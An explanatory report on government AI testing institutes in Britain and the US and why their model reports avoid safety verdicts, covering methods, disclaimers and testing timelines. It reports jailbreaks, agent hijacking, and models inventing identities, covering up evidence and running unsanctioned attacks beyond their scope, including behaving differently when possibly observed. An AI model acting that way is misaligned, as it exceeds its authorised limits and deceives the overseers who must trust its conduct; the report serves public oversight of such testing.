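# Why government AI test reports give no pass-fail verdicts or risk ratings

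## The institutes, their tests and the kinds of conclusion a report can reach

Since 2024, two government institutes, one British and one American, have tested the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They often do pre-deployment tests, for which the developer gives them access to a model before its public release. They publish some of the results. In a typical report, the testers state how many hacking exercises the model solved, how an older model did on the same exercises, and perhaps how they got around the model's protections. They do not say whether the model is safe, how risky it is, or whether the developer should have held it back.

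Other branches of government go further than the AI institutes. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Nobody prescribes a national standard after an AI test. This may be partly because of what the two institutes are and partly because of what their tests can measure.

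### Two institutes without power over releases

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute is a research directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, describes the mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. By its first anniversary, the institute had evaluated 16 models.

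UK AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026) notes. In 2024 the government planned to give the institute a statutory basis, which Ilott and Leung hoped would bring it power and independence. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute still could not legally compel a company to share a model.

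Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much access to models depends on goodwill. According to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading American developers in September to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Access varied by company. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) reports that UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026), however, said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

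The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the same month that the British institute was founded. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had by then told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response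 Practices* (2026). The institute's 2026 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 carry the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list includes no power to license or block a model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the total to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.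 In August 2026 the White House completed a separate framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, which is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework a month later.

The institutes differ considerably in money and staff. The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research. It still publishes guidance for developers and testers. The American institute's reports already lacked verdicts before this halt, when it was still publishing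 freely.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation measures how well the model's protections stop it from helping with harmful requests. The difference affects what a score means, because developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which most users will never use. A high score on such a version shows what the model could do for an attacker who got past every protection.

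The quickest capability test is a set of hundreds of questions that a computer puts to the model. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with the American centre, has 600 questions on topics such as how to synthesise a compound that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

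Because an attacker needs more than the knowledge that questions measure, the institutes also set agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and works through a job step by step without a person directing it. In a hacking task, the model usually has to break into a simulated computer system and find a piece of text hidden inside. The success rate on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that requires up to ten years of human experience.

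Agent tasks sometimes reveal behaviour that the test wasn't designed to score. Eastern Eye reports that in one UK AISI test, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions and then rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. The researchers reportedly stopped the exercise after about an hour. Such behaviour can be more alarming than a percentage score, but it is harder to compare between models.

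In expert red-teaming, a specialist in some threat, such as a microbiologist, takes the model through a realistic scenario and judges how useful its help would be. An uplift study uses ordinary people instead. As in a medical trial, one group gets the model and the other does without, and the uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do a potentially harmful task. Ilott and Leung mention novices and computer science undergraduates as typical participants. Of all the methods, this one comes closest to what a worried citizen wants to know, because it measures how much the model helps a would-be attacker. The method is still unsettled. The American centre released a first draft of guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, with comments open until February.

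In safeguard evaluations, testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or arranging requests so that the model answers what it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, which the department describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found some way around the protections of every system they tested.

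All these results depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability. Testers who do this badly will underestimate what the model can do.

### From a score to a certificate

Suppose a developer lets an institute test a new model, M. The testers give it 50 hacking exercises and ten attempts at each. The table shows six conclusions they might publish, roughly in order of strength.

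| Kind of conclusion | What the institute would publish about M |
|---|---|
| Raw score | M solved 30 of the 50 exercises at least once in ten attempts. |
| Comparison | M solved 30; an older model, R, solved 20; human professionals solved 35. |
| Capability threshold crossed | M has the level of hacking ability at which stated precautions become due. |
| Risk rating | The risk of serious harm from M's hacking ability is high. |
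| Pass-fail verdict | M meets, or does not meet, the standard for public release. |
| Certificate | A recognised body formally assures buyers and others that M meets the standard. |

Even the raw score depends on how the testers count successes. M solved 60 percent of the exercises at least once, but if 150 of its 500 attempts succeeded, its success rate per attempt is 30 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 60 percent figure is the relevant one for a patient attacker who can pay for many attempts. Readers can't interpret the score without knowing which method the testers used.

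For a comparison, the testers need a reference model, an already released model whose score serves as the yardstick, and they have to run it under the same conditions. If R had three attempts at each exercise and M had ten, some of the gap between 20 and 30 comes from the extra attempts. A human baseline takes more work, because the testers have to recruit professionals, decide how long they get and give them comparable tools. The institutes often publish comparisons. UK AISI compared OpenAI's model o1 with the older GPT-4o and found the two about level overall, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). On its website, UK AISI also reports how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This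 comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether those closed models were dangerous.

Testers can say that M has crossed a capability threshold only if someone has already written the threshold down. Suppose the threshold is "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and the testers agreed beforehand to treat success on five of the ten hardest exercises as the sign of it. M solved four. Announcing that M is below the threshold would be rash, since a few more days of elicitation might have produced a fifth success. A finding of "not crossed" takes more evidence than a finding of "crossed", because a success proves that a model has an ability but a failure proves only that these testers did not bring it out with these tools. At present, developers write most such thresholds and report on them in their system cards, the documents in which a company sets out its own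 tests and safety judgements on a model.

A risk rating is a graded judgement of how likely and how severe the harm from a model is, and most of the information it requires comes from outside the hacking test. If the developer offers M to ten vetted security firms, few attackers will use it, but if the developer publishes M's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards and run it at home. M scores 30 out of 50 in both cases, though the risk is plainly different. To rate the risk, the institute would need the results of a safeguard evaluation, the developer's release plan, and estimates of how many people want to do this kind of damage and how fast defenders repair their systems. Much of this would have to be guessed or gathered through intelligence work.

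A pass-fail verdict requires a standard, and whoever sets it has to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for what benefit. M's skill at finding weaknesses, for example, is useful to the people who repair them, and further exercises can't settle how to weigh that benefit against the risk. Standards may be on the way. Downing Street announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (December 2026) that UK AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. An institute could also give a verdict without rating the risk, because a standard can be narrow. It could fail any model that complies with more than one in a hundred requests from a fixed list of harmful ones. Such a verdict would be easy to reach, but the public would learn little from it about whether M is safe.

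Certification lets others rely on the verdict, so the certifying body has to say exactly which version of M it examined, how long the assurance lasts, what happens when the developer later adds a tool or changes the safeguards, and who is responsible if the certificate is wrong. A test report can leave all of this out.

The institutes' published model reports stay mostly on the two lowest rungs and also describe behaviour, and Ilott and Leung state that UK AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates". In November 2026 the institute's directors told the Prime Minister that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for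 global action*, 2026). UK AISI is willing to judge the whole field in public, so general caution does not explain why it holds back on particular models. The possible reasons are limited testing time, the lack of agreed thresholds, unwillingness to certify, confidentiality terms with developers, and information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, such as which model best helps an attacker.

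## What the published reports say instead of a verdict

UK AISI has refused to judge individual models since its first technical blog post, published on 20 May 2024. UK AISI (2024) tested five language models that the public was already using and identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The testers asked the models more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. Most of the models did about as well as human specialists who had web search and up to an hour per question. The best models solved more than half of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students but struggled with a set for university students.

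The testers were blunter about safeguards. They called all the models "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, because the models complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts under UK AISI's own attacks. The Green model complied with up to 28 percent of one set of harmful questions without any attack. "Highly vulnerable" is a judgement, but the institute set no limit beyond which a model would be too vulnerable. A company that wanted to stop using the Green model also could not find out which model it was. Only the developers received detailed findings, each on its own model.

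UK AISI closed the post by stating that its work gives no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". If its only concern had been endorsing a bad model, it could have declined to call models safe but still called some unsafe. It declined to do either, and it did so for models already in public use, where no release decision was at stake.

### The disclaimer of November 2024

Six months later, US AISI and UK AISI published a much longer disclaimer in section 1.1 of the technical report on their joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time they named the model. Anthropic received their first findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published the report four weeks after the release.

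In the first and most important sentence, the institutes tell readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any tested system is "safe or appropriate for release". These are separate questions, because it may be appropriate to release a dangerous model to a few vetted customers, and the institutes decline to answer either. They also decline to judge any "subcomponent" of a system, which would include a safeguard such as an output filter. The phrase "any evaluated AI system" also covers the older models they ran for comparison.

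The institutes explain that they measured only capabilities and safeguards in a narrow set of domains, with methods that are still changing. They call the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and say it applies only to one point in time. They add that assessing "the magnitude and probability of risks" would require a range of further factors, which the tests did not cover. A risk rating expresses both magnitude and probability, so the institutes rule out a rating as well as a verdict.

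They also point out that they tested a version from before the release, and that an updated version might give different results.

The institutes write that their comparisons between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and serve only scientific interpretation and research. Prompts and tools that suit one model may hamper another, and the testers gave every model the same number of attempts regardless of what an attempt cost. The disclaimer is still odd in a report whose charts repeatedly set Sonnet beside other models, because taken literally it would leave readers with little more than raw scores. The institutes end by stating that mentioning a commercial product does not mean NIST or the British department recommends it.

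None of this mentions capability thresholds. The institutes don't say in the disclaimer that Sonnet stayed below one, and they don't warn readers against concluding that it did.

### What takes the place of a judgement

Comparisons with other models are the most informative part of the Sonnet report, despite the disclaimer. US AISI and UK AISI compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They explain that the previous Sonnet and GPT-4o had been available to the public for months, which gives a point of reference for thinking about real-world effects. A reader can infer that if the new model is hardly better at hacking than one people have used since the summer without disaster, its release probably adds little danger.

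The institutes designed the test to estimate whether the new model performs significantly better than the reference models on tasks that could cause harm. They tuned the agent software mainly for the two Sonnet versions, so that any unfairness would tend to exaggerate the new model's lead, an approach they call conservative. The results were close. On the American set of 40 public hacking challenges, the new Sonnet solved 32.5 percent and the best reference model 35 percent. On the British tasks at "apprentice" level, the new Sonnet led by 36 percent to 29. US AISI and UK AISI give these figures in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and leave the conclusion to the reader.

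Comparing a new model with earlier ones is reassuring only if the earlier ones were acceptable, and nobody had established that. The comparison can also miss a gradual increase in capability. Ten models in a row could each be slightly better at hacking than the one before, and each would look unremarkable beside its predecessor, even though the last would be far more capable than the first.

Human baselines don't drift in this way, because experts don't improve every few months. In biology, where UK AISI withheld its own findings, US AISI compared Sonnet with PhD-level specialists on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Sonnet did significantly worse than the specialists on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables and, with software tools, did slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. But the baseline stops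 being informative at about the point where the public would start to worry. US AISI says that once a model matches experts on such questions, testers need other methods, such as uplift studies in a laboratory, to learn what this means for real experiments.

UK AISI's skill levels look more like thresholds. The scale runs from 0, no cybersecurity skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced nation state. A "technical non-expert" at level 1 might be a software engineer who knows little about security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, a "practitioner" has three to ten, and an "expert" is a veteran. The tasks in the Sonnet test went only as far as level 4, the expert level.

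However, the levels describe tasks rather than models. A reviewer estimates how skilled a person would have to be to solve a task, and the testers then count how many tasks at that level the model solves. Sonnet solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level tasks, but this does not mean it has 36 percent of an apprentice's skill, and UK AISI warns that the tasks may not resemble what people at that level do. UK AISI also did not attach a consequence to any level, such as tighter precautions once a model solves half of the practitioner tasks, so the testers could not use the scale to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

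The safeguard results need a judgement more than any of the others. US AISI got round Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI wrote that testers could "routinely" circumvent them. Both institutes add that this is "consistent with prior research" on other AI systems. That is true, as the May 2024 results had shown, and it indicates that Anthropic was no worse than its competitors. But it also makes the weakness seem normal, although a weakness is no less serious for being common.

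The institutes defend the lack of a verdict by noting that developers may use protections besides the safeguards inside a model, so these results cannot determine the model's risks on their own. They also note that people, developers and countries, including Britain and the United States, differ on what counts as a harmful request. The two governments can't easily issue a joint verdict on how well a model refuses harmful requests when they have not agreed on which requests it should refuse.

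### The same wording for o1

The institutes' December 2024 report on their joint test of OpenAI's o1 repeated the central sentence almost word for word (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They changed "in this report" to "herein" and called the set of domains "specific" instead of "narrow". They dropped the mention of safeguards because they ran no safeguard tests this time, but kept the clauses on risk, comparisons and endorsement.

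In a subsection on limits, the institutes also explain that the version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. It had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which the testers had to work around. The institutes therefore make no claims about the performance of any other version of o1, which would include the one the public uses.

One part of the o1 test did bear on the model's risk. Specialists from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and US AISI read the records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the exercises were and how the model's strengths and limitations would matter in real tasks of concern. But the institutes reported only scores in their headline findings. The model solved 45 percent of the 40 public challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best reference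 model.

OpenAI's system card for o1 contained the company's own evaluations and mentioned the government tests, but did not include the governments' scores. Those scores were in a separate document, with a disclaimer that warned against using them to judge whether o1 was safe.

### Stronger language in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws together two years of testing on more than 30 systems. The sentence about "safe" and "unsafe" does not appear in the web version. UK AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast and says it is not meant to compare particular models or developers. The report labels no model or company. The institute also took care not to present it as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

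When UK AISI left out the names, it made judgements about AI as a whole fairly freely. It writes that some barriers that confine risky research to trained specialists are eroding, and supports this with an experiment in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering viruses in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those with an AI model than for those with only the internet.

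UK AISI also judges that models are currently unlikely to be able to copy themselves across the internet in real-world conditions. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its simplified self-replication tests, compared with less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023. They did well at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, but badly at later ones, such as keeping their access to it. "Unlikely" is a rough estimate of real-world probability, which is one half of a risk rating. The institute can evidently make such estimates from test scores when it is describing the state of the art rather than one company's product.

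In the chapter on chemistry and biology, UK AISI writes that it continues to assess models against the developers' own risk thresholds, but it does not give the results. The institute may therefore have formed a view on whether models cross those thresholds without publishing it.

The skill levels were still somewhat loosely defined. In the report's summary, an apprentice has less than one year of experience, while in the glossary it is one to three years. This discrepancy hardly affects a chart of trends, but it would matter a great deal if precautions were required at apprentice level.

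In April 2026, UK AISI went back to naming the model it tested, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a little over a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI called Mythos Preview a "step up" and concluded that it can "at least" attack small company systems with weak defences on its own if it already has access to the network.

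The headline findings of 2024 include nothing like this sentence. UK AISI states what Mythos Preview could do to a certain kind of real target, without comparing it to an older model. If a government had set this ability as a threshold in advance, the same sentence would mean that the model had crossed it. The words "at least" make the claim a minimum. UK AISI adds that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

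UK AISI's Mythos post does not include the 2024 disclaimer. UK AISI describes the limits of its tests but does not warn readers against drawing conclusions about safety or release. It advises organisations that could become victims to install security updates, control who has access and keep proper logs, but it gives Anthropic no advice. UK AISI expects more models with such abilities and seems to treat their arrival as something to forecast and prepare for.

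Later posts kept this tone. UK AISI described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In May 2026 it wrote that these abilities had a growing potential to become "tangible risks" for British organisations within months. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. The institute also explained that it tracks progress so that governments can prepare, while bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advise businesses.

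In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it had put the model in a simulated security exercise with the filters against hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after the testers rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

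UK AISI calls these attacks "unsanctioned", which implies there was a rule against them. The instructions specified what the model could attack, and the model went beyond them. This is closer to a failed test than any hacking score, since even a high score breaks no rule. UK AISI still reports it as a rate and compares it with the rates of older models. It thinks Astra might attempt the same outside a simulation. Its main stated limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. It also says that how to fully assess a model's behaviour, including failures that no earlier model has shown, is an urgent and open technical question.

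UK AISI used the strongest wording so far on 1 December 2026, when it described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). It had tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building, with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. UK AISI added that the models' real abilities probably exceed what it had shown.

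Like a threshold, the prediction set a level before the test. But no precaution depended on that level, so the institute could only express surprise when the models exceeded it.

UK AISI attached many caveats to the result, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran without their safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and the testers had turned off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration error had also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI also noted that a real attacker would have to gain entry and avoid or outpace any security team. These caveats all concern how far the result applies to real networks. In their 2024 disclaimer, the institutes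 went further and refused to draw a whole class of conclusions, however good the test.

Other bodies drew the conclusions about risk. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but cautioned that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the developer's own investigation of GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills and concludes that the model "meets the critical threshold". UK AISI has thus become more willing to say that a result is alarming, but it still leaves it to others to say how dangerous the result is.

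### The reports on Chinese models

The American reports on Chinese models are much less reserved. On 30 September 2025 CAISI announced its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker slips instructions to an AI agent to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole login details in the simulation.

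From this CAISI concluded that the shortcomings may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and American national security. It doesn't say how likely or severe the harm is, so this is not a risk rating. But the two institutes had written nothing comparable about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards they had also bypassed in most cases. The difference is partly fair, because by the autumn of 2025 the best American models resisted common jailbreaks much better than models had a year earlier, and a compliance rate of 94 percent was now out of line with what competitors achieved. The rest is framing, since CAISI called the weakness a risk in a Chinese developer's model after the institutes had described a similar one in an American developer's model as consistent with earlier research.

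Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in the same announcement. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a verdict in the everyday sense, and probably the harshest in any of these publications. But he was judging foreign AI as a category, and none of the 19 benchmarks measured whether a country should depend on foreign suppliers. His judgment would have been the same if DeepSeek's models had refused more requests.

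CAISI's work on an American product was presented very differently that month. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how CAISI's experts had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, the experts could take over the systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites, succeeding about 50 percent of the time. This is arguably as serious as anything in the DeepSeek announcement, but the public learned of it from OpenAI, which presented it as an example of successful cooperation.

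The difference in tone also follows from CAISI's instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess their adoption, the state of international competition and possible foreign influence. Its reports therefore cover matters that have little to do with dangerous abilities. In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. To assess censorship, it measured how often the model's answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points, which they did about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. It also counted downloads to gauge the model's popularity, but did not say whether the model is safe.

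By the following spring the political language had gone and a single number had taken its place. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the frontier by about eight months. To calculate this, CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

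$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into points, so that 200 more points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

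The method is sound enough for its purpose, and it usefully showed a longer lag than the roughly two months DeepSeek's own figures had suggested. But the lag only shows how models compare with each other, and the scale has no threshold above which a model is considered dangerous.

The two governments worked together again to test Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Its main finding is that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the most recent frontier models at hacking. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of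 the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

Further down, the institutes report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. They conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, in nearly the same words that UK AISI used for Mythos Preview in April. The April finding came with the phrase "step up" and a list of urgent advice, whereas the July finding appeared below a headline about how far Kimi K3 lagged. A company with a badly defended network has no reason to care that other models are better at breaking in, but it might well care that this one would soon be free to download.

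The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. They give no comparable result for the American models, because they had disabled those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They do not recommend whether Moonshot should go ahead with the release. There is no stated standard that the model passed or failed, or stated threshold that it crossed, either here or in the announcements on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking.

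### The highest rung in each report

The table places each publication on the scale from a raw score to a certificate. The third column includes any findings the testers added that don't fit on the scale.

| Publication | Model named | Highest rung reached | Disclaimer or stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, May 2024 update | No | Comparison with human experts | No assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe" |
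| US AISI and UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Comparison | No indication of safety or fitness for release |
| US AISI and UK AISI on o1, December 2024 | Yes | Comparison | Same wording, plus limits of the version tested |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Comparison, plus an ungraded warning of risk | None in the announcement |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | Comparison | None on safety |
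| UK AISI, trends report, December 2025 | No | Comparison, plus judgements on AI as a whole | Not a forecast or a ranking of models |
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Comparison, plus a statement of real-world ability | Limits of the tests |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Comparison | None on safety |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | Comparison, plus a statement of real-world ability | Preliminary; limits of the tests |
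| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, September 2026, as told by Help Net Security | Yes | Comparison, plus a description of rule-breaking | Limits of the simulation |
| UK AISI on Zero Energy, December 2026, as told by Help Net Security | Yes | Comparison, plus a statement of ability in a simulated network | Limits of the simulation |

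## Limited testing time and what a score can show

In both of their joint reports, US AISI and UK AISI give their short access to the models as one reason for caution. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 "during a limited period of access" before release, and they expected users to find ways to improve the models' performance that the testers had missed. They don't explain how this led them to give no verdict.

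1. Testers have a new model for only a few days or weeks before its release.
2. In that time they discover only part of what it can do, so their score is a lower bound on its ability.
3. A lower bound cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.
4. The testers therefore have no grounds for calling the model safe.

Let $a$ be the highest score that anyone could get out of the model with unlimited skill and patience, $s$ the score the testers got, and $T$ the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. If the testers' score is a lower bound, then $s \le a$, and

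$$s \ge T \;\Rightarrow\; a \ge T, \qquad \text{but} \qquad s < T \;\not\Rightarrow\; a < T.$$

Finding a dangerous ability in a model proves more than failing to find one. Testers may need only an hour to show that the ability exists, but they can search for months without ruling it out.

The logic is sound, but it relies on the weak assumptions that scores can be too low but never too high, and that "safe" is the only verdict an institute could give.

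### How long testers get

Developers and testers sometimes state how long an outside test lasted. The blogger miclchen collected such statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using research by Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checking the results. Many companies don't say how long testing lasted, so the cases below may not be typical. METR is an independent organisation that tests how well models work on their own.

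| Model and release date | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
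| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks. UK AISI had less than a sixth of that time to test Opus 4.6.

These periods are also short by UK AISI's own standards. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. A "light" test consists of automated questions and tasks. It takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and UK AISI has low confidence that it brings out a model's most advanced abilities. If the results are worrying or surprising, the testers move to a "standard" test, which takes one to two weeks. They tailor prompts and tools to the model by hand, develop new attacks on its safeguards and call in some outside experts. An "elevated" test, with full expert red-teaming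 and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks.

The eight days for Opus 4.5 would have been enough for a standard test only if the testers had skipped the light one or run both at once. Three working days are barely enough for a light test and leave no time to check and report the results before release. None of UK AISI's testing periods was long enough for an elevated test. UK AISI calls the tiers an ideal it is working towards, so it may not have followed them in these cases.

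Tiered testing can also miss an ability. A bad result on the light test triggers the more thorough ones, so if the light test doesn't detect the ability, testing may end there. UK AISI acknowledges that it doesn't know how often lighter tests produce such false negatives.

UK AISI tries to save time by preparing before the model arrives. Its staff design, review and approve the experiments in advance, and draft the report, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. It has also considered doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model but available earlier. Doing this work early leaves more of the access period for elicitation, which testers can't do until they have the model.

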